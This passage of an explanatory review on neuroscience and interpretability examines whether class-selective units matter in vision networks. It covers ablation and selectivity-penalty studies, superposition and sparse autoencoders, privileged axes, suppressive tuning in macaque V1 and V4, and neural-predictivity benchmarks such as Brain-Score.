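Physiologists have long assumed that sharply tuned neurons, such as the one that responded to Halle Berry, matter most. Lindsay traces this assumption partly to the period when experimenters could record only one neuron at a time. Network researchers adopted it too, but they can test it by ablating each unit in turn and checking whether losing the selective ones hurts performance most.

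### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index that physiologists use for neurons:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean response to the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean response to all other classes. A channel's response is its output averaged over all positions. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

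A useful unit can have a low score. Suppose a network sorts pictures into five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle, and one unit averages 6 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Then μ_rest is 24/9, or about 2.7, and the unit scores only 0.38, although it separates animals from vehicles very well. A nearly silent unit that averages 0.01 for one class and 0 for the rest scores 1. Morcos and colleagues knew that the index undervalues units with information about several classes, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which captures such information, and got similar results.

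### Damage to the whole network

Morcos and colleagues ablated units by fixing their output at zero and measured how much the network's error on new pictures rose. They then calculated the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error, which would be 1 if removing the more selective of two units always raised the error more.

| Network | Training pictures | Selectivity and damage |
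|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Correlation of 0.095 |
| 11-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) | Correlation of −0.428 |
| 50-layer residual network | ImageNet | Selective units no more damaging than others |

The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and its later layers showed no relationship. This makes sense, because an edge filter has low class selectivity (every class contains edges) but all the later layers depend on it.

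Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales units' outputs, reduced class selectivity and made networks more tolerant of ablation. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them, or visualising the features of single units, "may be misleading". They cautioned that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves.

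### Damage to one class

Average accuracy can hide a large effect on a single class. In a network that recognises 100 classes, for example, removing unit A might lower accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points and leave the others unchanged, so overall accuracy would fall by 0.3 points. Removing unit B might lower accuracy on every class by 1 point, so overall accuracy would fall by 1 point. Judged by overall accuracy, unit B would look more than three times as important, even though removing unit A does far more damage to one class.

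Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found many units like A in AlexNet and in an 18-layer residual network. One unit in an AlexNet trained on pictures of places responded most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

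The more selective a unit was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but the more it lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

With 365 classes, at least one will probably get worse by chance whatever the experimenters remove, so damage to the worst-hit class can be misleading. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each of which mixes the activity of many units. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units did. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, based on the unit's selectivity for each class. On networks not used in training, it was right 38 per cent of the time, well above chance for 365 classes, but it was still wrong for most units.

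A class usually depends on several units. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### What ablation cannot test

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removing single units from a trained network is a poor way to decide whether selectivity matters. If two units detect beds and either is enough for the next layer, removing one has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not need to detect beds. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who found no benefit from selectivity when they removed units one at a time but some benefit when they removed many together. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the same problem in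 a recent vision model, where disabling one mechanism in a single block had almost no effect because other blocks compensated.

The remaining units also learned their weights while the ablated unit was present. Ablation therefore shows how well the trained network performs without that unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. For example, the face-recognition network recovered completely after retraining without its face filters.

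*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units does more damage early in training than later.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the error that training minimises:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI

The first part is the usual classification error, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the second part, μ_SI is the average selectivity index, taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. This average leaves out the output layer because its units have to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

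With α at −1, for example, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.57 would reduce it by about the same amount.

They trained each network from 20 different random starts at each setting. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and pictures | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
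| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25 per cent at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out one possible cause, that units had gone silent for most pictures, which would also raise the index.

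Penalizing class selectivity during training gives stronger evidence than ablation about whether networks need class-selective units. The penalty applies to all the units at once, so spare copies of a unit cannot mask the effect, and the network can still learn another solution.

A network trained with the penalty could keep its selectivity by spreading it over several units. Suppose one unit averages 5 for cats and 4 for everything else, and another averages 4 for every class. Their selectivity scores are only 0.11 and 0, but subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, a perfect score. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, but in the last two convolutional layers the highest possible selectivity hardly changed. The penalty therefore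 reduced selectivity in most of the network rather than just spreading it across units, but information about class remained easy to extract near the output.

The experiment shows that a network can classify pictures well with very little class selectivity in its units. The selective units in an ordinary network may still matter, since penalised training produces a different network. Zhou's AlexNet loses much of its ability to recognise waterfalls when one unit is removed, even if another AlexNet could have learned to recognise them without such a unit. Zhou's result is therefore more relevant to explaining a particular network.

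Neither experiment is a reason to dismiss edge or curve units, which are selective for features rather than classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which removing units with strong orientation selectivity did more damage than removing units with weak selectivity.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Removing a part can have a large and specific effect and still mislead researchers about what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. The simulated chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still produced its first picture.

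Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* performs a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that happened to be essential for starting that game and not the others. A neuroscientist might call it a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", but it is not specialised for *Donkey Kong*, and a fourth game might need it as well.

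Tuning curves were similarly misleading about what transistors do. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as did the brightness of the screen.

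Nearly half of the chip's transistors were essential for every game, whereas losing most single units barely affects an image classifier. But the false inference from the lesions is just as easy to make with a network. When Zhou and colleagues removed one unit, accuracy fell most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The damage alone doesn't reveal what these classes have in common. Judging by the photographs that activated the unit, the common feature may be signs or lettering on a white background. Ablation can show which classes depend on a unit, but researchers need other evidence to work out what the unit detects.

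Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if experimenters could make the chip perform one operation at a time. Network researchers can do something similar by testing an ablated network on pictures that differ in only one feature, such as bedrooms with and without a visible bed.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

In a second 2020 paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often rely on explanations that feel right. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. When other researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, several saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector produced similar maps too. The maps looked convincing because people expect edges to matter, but they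 revealed little about the network.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim about selective units into one that an experiment could refute. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to test. The claim that networks contain such units is testable, but finding some would not show that they matter. A better claim is that removing them lowers accuracy. In the strongest version, removing curve units should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and removing more selective units should lower it more. This version also includes the rival prediction that, if the network relies more on features spread over several units, removing the corresponding pattern of activity should do more damage than removing any single unit.

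Most of the evidence on the curve units in InceptionV1 concerns what they respond to and how the network builds them, so this experiment would add something new. Zhou and colleagues ran a more similar experiment with beds and waterfalls, but they compared single units with random directions, and that comparison does not test the rival prediction.

Some recent work has started to test patterns spread over several units. *SALVE* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the dominant pattern of activity for each class in a ResNet-18 and in a vision transformer. Suppressing the pattern for churches reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and left accuracy on the other classes largely intact. The effect was much larger and more specific to one class than the effect of removing the bed unit on bedrooms, though the networks and classes were different.

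Other recent results are less favourable to selectivity as a guide:

- *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 units that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring their activity did not improve the reconstruction of the pictures.
- *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested patterns of activity associated with particular classes in a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing a class's patterns hurt other classes more than the class itself.

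Neither paper repeats the 2018 comparison between the selectivity index and the damage from removing single units. But as the transformer result suggests, a unit can respond most strongly to churches and still lower the network's score for "church" if its outgoing weights are negative. The index cannot detect this because it measures only how strongly a unit responds.

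## Units that respond to several things

Most of the comparisons so far pair a single unit with a single neuron or one kind of neuron. This makes sense only if each unit has one meaning, but many units and neurons respond to several things.

### Polysemantic units and mixed selectivity

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting some subtle property they share. The team also saw one way such units arise, in which the layer after the car detector (unit 447) spreads the response to cars over several units that mainly detect dogs.

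Neuroscientists say a neuron has *mixed selectivity* when its response depends on several things at once. Fusi and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why neurons mix* that this can be useful. Suppose a monkey sees a red or green light and should press a button for red under rule 1, but for green under rule 2. One neuron fires for red, another fires under rule 2, and a mixed neuron fires only for red under rule 2.

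| Light | Rule | Colour neuron | Rule neuron | Mixed neuron | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

A later neuron cannot compute the right answer from a weighted sum of the colour and rule neurons alone. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two "yes" rows add up to the same total as the sums for the two "no" rows, so no threshold separates them. Including the mixed neuron makes a weighted sum sufficient, because colour + rule − 2 × mixed gives 0, 1, 1, 0 for the four rows.

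This brain uses three neurons for two variables, so it is not short of neurons. It has a mixed neuron because the combination of red and rule 2 matters. InceptionV1's task does not depend on any combination of cat faces and car fronts, and the usual explanation of its polysemantic units is that the network has more features to represent than units. A neuron could respond to several things for either reason, so mixed selectivity in cortex is weak evidence that a brain is short of neurons.

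### Three features in two units

The idea that a network represents more features than it has units is called *superposition*. Each feature gets its own direction, meaning its own pattern of activity over several units. Two units can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Direction | Unit one | Unit two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
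| Cat | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Cars, cats and horses all change the output of unit one, and cars and cats also change the output of unit two. To detect a car, the next layer can multiply the two outputs by −0.5 and 0.87 and add the results. A car gives 0.25 + 0.75, or 1, whereas a horse or a cat gives −0.5. Setting negative sums to zero then leaves a response only to the car.

The method fails when features occur together. When a picture contains both a horse and a car, the two units output 0.5 and 0.87, so the next layer detects each at only half strength. If the picture also contains a cat, the three patterns cancel and both units output 0. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely appear together.

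A researcher who looked only at the images that most strongly activate each unit would find a horse unit and a car unit, and might conclude that the network has no cat detector. Gorton's missing curve detectors were a real example of this. If all three directions rotate by 60 degrees, unit one's responses become 0.5 for horses, −1 for cars and 0.5 for cats. Both horses and cats now activate it most strongly, so it looks polysemantic, even though the angles between the three features have not changed.

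### Looking for directions

Researchers who suspect superposition need a way to find the directions. One way is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used. Training it minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x is the layer's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's description of it as a sum of patterns, fᵢ is the amount of each pattern (never negative), and λ sets the penalty on the amounts. Each pattern has a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the amounts by making the patterns larger.

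In our example, a car produces the activity (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a pattern for cars describes this with a single amount of 1. An autoencoder whose patterns lie along the two units needs amounts of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the car pattern, provided that cars are common enough to justify having one.

A pattern that is easy to describe might still have no effect on what the network does. Ablation can test whether it has one, and *SALVE* used ablation to test the pattern for churches.

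Researchers also need a way to judge whether a direction is easier to understand than a unit. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated this judgement in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their *interpretability index* is the average similarity among the five images that most activate a unit or direction, as measured by a separate network that compares how images look.

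Klindt and colleagues checked the index against people using an earlier experiment, in which volunteers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. The volunteers then guessed which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The researchers wrote a program that picks whichever new image is more similar to one of the nine strong ones. For early layers of a ResNet50, the program's agreement with the volunteers reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so the researchers used only an early layer, with 256 units, from a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

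The main method for finding directions was K-means clustering, which groups images that produce similar activity and takes each group's centre as a direction. These directions had a higher average index than the units and did better than directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis and a sparse autoencoder. The simulated volunteer also predicted responses along them more accurately, even for images that produced only moderate activity. The gain was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by object category.

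A simpler test was to add the activity of two units at a time. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the easier one alone, but a sizable minority were easier. Units that were already easy to interpret gained least from being paired.

These results show that units are not always the easiest things to interpret, but they are weaker evidence for superposition. Untrained networks also had directions that were more interpretable than their units, so the gap can appear without any learned features. K-means also has an advantage on an index that gives higher scores to look-alike images, because it groups images that produce similar activations in the network.

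Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on published recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). One set had 449 recording sites and 1,379 pictures of faces and objects, and the other had 159 neurons from the face patch AM and 2,100 pictures of faces. In both, the directions were more interpretable than single sites or neurons. The scientists who first published the AM recordings had concluded that individual neurons there represent separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues found that directions matched such properties even better.

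Directions over many neurons can therefore be easier to interpret than single neurons in both systems. But this could also be true of a brain with mixed selectivity and plenty of neurons, or one that represents each feature with several noisy neurons.

### Why units may still be special

If features can lie in any direction, the units may be an arbitrary set of axes. Many standard comparisons between networks and brains cannot show whether they are. Representational similarity analysis, for instance, measures how much patterns of activity differ from one another, which does not change when all the patterns are rotated together.

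Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that does depend on the units. For two networks of the same size, it finds the best one-to-one pairing of their units and averages the correlations between the paired tuning curves. For networks of different sizes, it divides the matches:

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the responses of unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is this pair's share of the match. Every unit within a network has the same total share.

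This rule prevents the common mistake of judging a very wide layer similar to almost anything because it contains a good partner for every unit. Khosla and Williams imagine two networks with nothing in common and a third that contains the units of both. If each unit is paired with its best match, the third network matches each of the others perfectly, but under soft matching it scores only 0.5 with each. Searching a large network for the unit most like a given neuron can lead to the same mistake.

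We can also use the measure to test whether the units are special. In our example, a network and an exact copy have a score of 1. Rotating the copy's directions by 60 degrees lowers the score to 0.5, although the distances between horse, car and cat stay the same. If two separately trained networks had arbitrary axes, rotating one of them at random would not systematically change their score.

Khosla and Williams compared networks that started from different random weights, networks with different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and networks trained on different sets of pictures (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In each comparison, the score was highest with the original units and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The two networks' units were more alike than chance would explain, though far from identical.

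This test shows that units are better than randomly chosen axes, but not that they are the best axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) adds a useful comparison for language models by also searching for the rotation with the highest score. If a network's own axes were fully special, no rotation would score higher than they do.

Khosla and Williams suggest that units are special because the cut-off at zero applies to each unit separately. With a cut-off, the cat in our table produces 0 in both units, so the next layer receives no signal from it. After the 60-degree turn, this happens to the car instead. Turning the axes therefore changes what the next layer receives, so training can favor some axes over others. The conference abstract *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* considers another explanation, that axes for faces,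 places and food exist because these categories matter to people. It objects that networks given no information about the categories' importance also have class-selective units.

The evidence that brains share these axes is weaker. Khosla and Williams compared four classifiers with human fMRI recordings. Under soft matching, all four were closer to the ventral stream than to other visual pathways, and convolutional networks were closer to it than transformers were. But they did not rotate the axes in this comparison, and each voxel averages the activity of many neurons. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes agree between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. This claim is needed to justify comparing units with neurons, but the conference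 abstract gives no figures, so the agreement could be only slightly better than chance.

A network can have both special axes and superposition. Its units may align more closely with its features than random axes would, while some features are still spread across several units.

### Neurons with two features

A neuron can also respond to two things in opposite ways. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 fire steadily even when the screen is grey. One kind of picture raises this baseline rate and another lowers it.

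They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys looked at thousands of pictures for 120 milliseconds each. They then trained digital twins of the neurons and kept those whose responses the twins predicted reasonably well, 443 in V1 but only 205 in V4. The twins predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

To separate neurons that rarely respond from those that respond in both directions, they used skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of responses is:

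skewness = average of ((r − mean) / standard deviation)³

A neuron whose responses spread equally above and below their average has a skewness of 0. One that fires equally strongly for a tenth of the pictures and is silent for the rest has a skewness of about 2.7. The neurons fell along a continuum, and Franke and colleagues chose 2 as a convenient dividing line. By that standard, 315 of the V1 neurons (about 71 per cent) and 168 of the V4 neurons (about 82 per cent) were non-sparse.

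The images that least activated these neurons were as similar to one another as the images that most activated them. In V1, the least activating images contained stripes that differed from the preferred stripes in angle, width, phase or texture, often in several of these. This differs from the standard models, in which an ideal simple cell responds least to its preferred pattern with light and dark reversed, and the images that least activate an ideal complex cell have no common pattern. In V4, the suppressing images had their own characteristic contours, colours and textures. The team found similar pairs of features in the visual cortex of mice.

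Most of this evidence comes from the twins. In the recordings, the test picture that the twin ranked lowest usually did reduce a non-sparse neuron's firing below baseline, but there were only 75 test pictures for V1 and 150 for V4. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested this more directly in V4. Their models chose the ten most exciting and ten most suppressing pictures for each neuron from 500,000 photographs, and they showed both sets in a later recording session. A typical exciting picture produced a stronger response than 98.5 per cent of randomly chosen photographs, and a typical suppressing one produced a stronger response than only 5.5 per cent. The suppressing pictures also lowered firing below its level during the grey screen that followed.

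Their electrodes could pick up several neurons at once, and mixing neurons with different preferences would make the responses look less lopsided. Franke and colleagues separated the spikes of individual neurons, so this problem affects their recordings less. The two studies support each other because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

### What the strongest images leave out

The nine-weight edge filter described earlier shows how a raised baseline changes a response. With its original bias of −5, it outputs 25 for a border that is bright on the left and 0 for both an even patch and the mirror image. With a bias of +30, the three outputs become 60, 30 and 0, so the filter now distinguishes an even patch from the mirror image. The border that is bright on the left produces the largest output in both cases.

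A non-sparse neuron's most exciting inputs and top photographs therefore show only one end of its tuning. The other end is hard to guess from these images. Gondur and colleagues found that V4 neurons with similar preferred features usually had different suppressing ones. Franke and colleagues found that images that suppress one neuron often excite others, so the brain does not simply ignore the suppressing features.

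Knowing a neuron's most and least activating images helps to predict its responses to ordinary pictures, but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. Franke and colleagues measured how similar each picture was to these two images. For non-sparse V4 neurons, the two similarities explained an average of 23 per cent of the variation in the twin's predictions, compared with 4 per cent when random images replaced both. Replacing only the least activating image also reduced the variation explained.

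Gondur and colleagues asked people to predict the responses of model V4 neurons by choosing which of two pictures would produce the larger response. Beforehand, volunteers saw examples of pictures that excited the neuron, pictures that suppressed it, both or neither. They learned the right answer after each choice and averaged 80.5 per cent correct. Those who had seen both kinds did best, while those who had seen only exciting pictures did about as well as those who had seen no examples. This is evidence against explaining a V4 neuron by its top images alone.

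For units from a middle layer of ResNet50, however, exciting pictures alone helped people as much as both kinds together, and people who had seen only suppressing pictures did worse. The usual method of explaining a unit by the pictures that excite it may therefore work better for network units than for neurons.

### Suppression in network units

Gondur and colleagues measured skewness in several brain areas and in ResNet50. They measured the network's units after the cut-off at zero.

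| Macaque area | Median skewness | ResNet50 layer | Median skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.17 | Early | 0.99 |
| V4 | 0.87 and 0.41 (two datasets) | Middle | 2.06 |
| IT | 0.69 | Late | 4.43 |

V1 neurons are similar to units in a network's early layers, but the later stages differ. Units in deep layers are silent for most pictures and respond strongly to a few, whereas neurons in inferotemporal cortex (IT) fire both above and below their baseline rate, at least as much as V1 neurons do.

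The cut-off explains part of this difference, since it replaces every negative total with zero. But removing it does not make the units behave like V4 neurons. Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of unit activity. Their predictions were worse when they used the totals before the cut-off than when they used the outputs after it, even though the totals contain more information. They conclude that a unit's exciting feature may match something in V4 while its suppressing feature does not. When they added a step that could combine the units in new ways and apply a new cut-off, predictions from the totals improved.

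The suppressing half of a neuron's range also carries more information about objects. A classifier needed 2.5 times as many model V4 neurons to name objects with the same accuracy when it could use only their strong responses. The figure was 1.6 for the totals of ResNet50 units.

Suppression shapes what a network unit detects. In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) point out that about half the weights in a typical network are negative. The usual account describes a rabbit detector as adding up evidence of ears, eyes and legs, which leaves these weights out. The researchers argue that negative weights stop a unit from responding to pictures that would otherwise excite it, and they tested this by removing negative connections. They also developed a form of feature visualisation that shows what a unit's negative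 weights respond to.

Researchers could compare a unit with a V4 neuron using both the images that most excite them and the images that most suppress them. If the same image most excites both but different features suppress them, they will respond differently to any picture that contains the exciting feature and a feature that suppresses only one of them.

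## Predicting neural responses from network activations

To compare a whole network with a brain area, researchers usually predict each neuron's responses from all the units in a layer together, rather than looking for a single unit that behaves like that neuron. They then rank networks by how accurate the predictions are. High scores on this measure, called *neural predictivity*, are the main evidence for the claim that deep networks are the best available models of the ventral stream, but they are easy to mistake for evidence about what the networks' units do.

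### From activations to a score

The researcher starts with recordings of neurons' responses to a set of pictures. She shows the network the same pictures and reads the output of every unit in one layer. For each neuron, she then looks for weights that turn the units' outputs into that neuron's firing rate. *Ridge regression*, a common way to find them, minimises

Σₖ (yₖ − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₖ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where yₖ is the neuron's response to picture k, xᵢₖ is the output of unit i for that picture, and wᵢ is the unit's weight.

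The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression on a layer with more units than there are pictures could reproduce every recorded response, including the noise, and still fail on new pictures. Suppose that two units both output 5 for a picture and the neuron fires 5 spikes. Weights of 100 and −99 predict this correctly, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the second unit outputs 5.1 for a new picture, the large weights predict −4.9 spikes and the small ones 5.05. The penalty favours the small weights because their squares add up to 0.5, compared with 19,801 for the large ones.

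Some neurons give noisier recordings than others and need a larger penalty. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a typical current procedure, which tries 21 values of λ and picks one for each neuron or voxel.

The regression has to predict responses to pictures that it did not use to find the weights. The best-known version of this test is Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, set out its formula for inferior temporal cortex (IT), which uses responses at 168 recording sites in macaques to 3,200 pictures of objects. Brain-Score divides the pictures into ten parts, fits the weights on nine of them, predicts the responses to the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Instead of ridge regression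 it uses partial least squares, which first reduces the layer to 25 weighted sums of units. The score is

score = (1/ceiling) × average over the ten parts of (median r over the sites)

where r is the correlation between a site's predicted and recorded responses.

Dividing the correlation by the *noise ceiling* corrects for the neurons' own variability, as in the mouse experiments. Brain-Score estimates the ceiling by correlating responses from half of the showings with those from the other half, which gives 0.82 for these recordings. A network with a median correlation of 0.50 therefore scores 0.50/0.82, or 0.61. Other studies report the squared correlation, so 0.61 in one paper and 0.37 in another can describe an equally good fit.

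### Comparing pairs of pictures instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which researchers used in the V1 and hippocampus comparisons, needs no fitted weights. For each pair of pictures, the researcher calculates

D(j, k) = 1 − corr(xⱼ, xₖ)

where xⱼ is the list of all the units' outputs for picture j. She does the same with the responses of the neurons or voxels, and then correlates the two sets of differences. With 515 pictures there are 132,355 pairs.

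Regression can ignore unhelpful units but RSA cannot, so the two methods can disagree about the same layer. If only one of a layer's 100 units carries the information that a group of neurons represents, the layer can score well by regression and badly by RSA. Neural predictivity therefore measures whether a layer contains the information, while RSA also depends on how much of the layer's activity that information accounts for.

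RSA results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture. If researchers leave this shared pattern in the data, the calculated differences mostly reflect how strongly each picture drives the whole area. Whether untrained networks resemble V1 more than trained ones is disputed, and Leutenegger traced the untrained network's advantage to leaving this pattern in. The untrained network led by 0.116 in the Natural Scenes Dataset with the pattern left in, but the difference was −0.009 after Leutenegger removed the effect of overall response strength from both sides of the comparison.

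### The first results

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues built a model from convolutional networks they had selected for accuracy at recognising objects. The model predicted the responses of neurons in V4 and IT, although they had not designed it to match recordings from those areas.

In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), Cadieu, Hong and colleagues compared this model with AlexNet, a third deep network and three older kinds of model. They made 1,960 pictures of 49 objects from seven categories, varying the objects' position, size and angle and placing them on unrelated backgrounds. Two macaques saw each picture about 47 times, for a tenth of a second each time, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

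A network has an unfair advantage in such a comparison because it has thousands of noiseless units. Cadieu and colleagues therefore matched the number of features in each model to the number of recording sites, and matched the noise too. With these controls, the best deep networks separated the seven categories about as well as IT did. Simple models of V1 and V2 had performed barely above chance on the same task, and HMAX, the hand-built model that later did well at matching V1, was only slightly better. The models that separated the categories best also predicted IT responses best.

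This result suggested that better classifiers would also be better models of the brain. In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which made it possible to check this for many networks at once. Scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, but the trend flattened among the most accurate networks. Cadieu and colleagues had cautioned that it was "yet to be determined" whether the networks relied on mechanisms similar to those of the primate visual system.

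### Better classifiers that match no better

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reported that the trend had reversed. In three experiments, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were worse at predicting IT responses. Using recordings that showed which parts of a picture drove the neurons, they also found that the networks relied on different visual features from those IT encodes, and that this mismatch grew with accuracy. A training method called the neural harmonizer, which aligns a network's representations with those of people, reversed it, so the trade-off can be avoided.

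The networks in such rankings differ in many ways, including size, design and training images. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) separated these factors by training over 600 networks with different numbers of weights and training images. They scored each network on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on behaviour, by comparing which objects the network and primates confuse with each other.

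They fitted a curve to each kind of score:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in fixed units. The first number in each formula is the score that the curve approaches as C grows. By these formulas, a hundredfold increase in computation closes about 24 per cent of the remaining gap for behaviour and 52 per cent for neurons, but the neural curve has much less room to rise. If both scores stood at 0.40, two hundredfold increases would raise the behavioural score to 0.54 and then 0.65, and the neural score to 0.44 and then 0.46.

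The behavioural limit of 1 is less secure than the levelling off of the neural score, because it extrapolates far beyond the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained. The neural score levelled off at similar values across several network designs, although they started from different points. ResNets and EfficientNets, which are convolutional, had fairly high neural scores even before training, while vision transformers started lower and needed more data.

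Networks trained on photographs of places matched neural responses less closely than networks trained on pictures of varied objects, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. Adding pictures improved the match more than adding weights did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, as the amount of computation C grows, it is best to increase the number of pictures roughly as C^0.7 and the number of weights as C^0.3.

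The two studies differ on whether the neural match falls or levels off, perhaps because they used different recordings and networks. Neither supports the expectation from 2014 that a more accurate classifier will be a better model of IT.

### Scale and training in DINOv3

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, found more encouraging results with networks that learn without labels. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers from Meta. The researchers trained eight versions, with 21 million to 7 billion weights, and compared their activations with human fMRI and magnetoencephalography recordings. Using larger networks, training them longer and training them on pictures like those people usually see all improved the match.

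To test the effect of training images, researchers trained three networks of the same size and design on 10 million images each. One network was trained on images from the web and other everyday sources, another on satellite photographs, and the third on microscope images of cells. The human-centred images from everyday sources produced the best match to neural responses. Because the networks shared a design, design alone cannot explain the difference.

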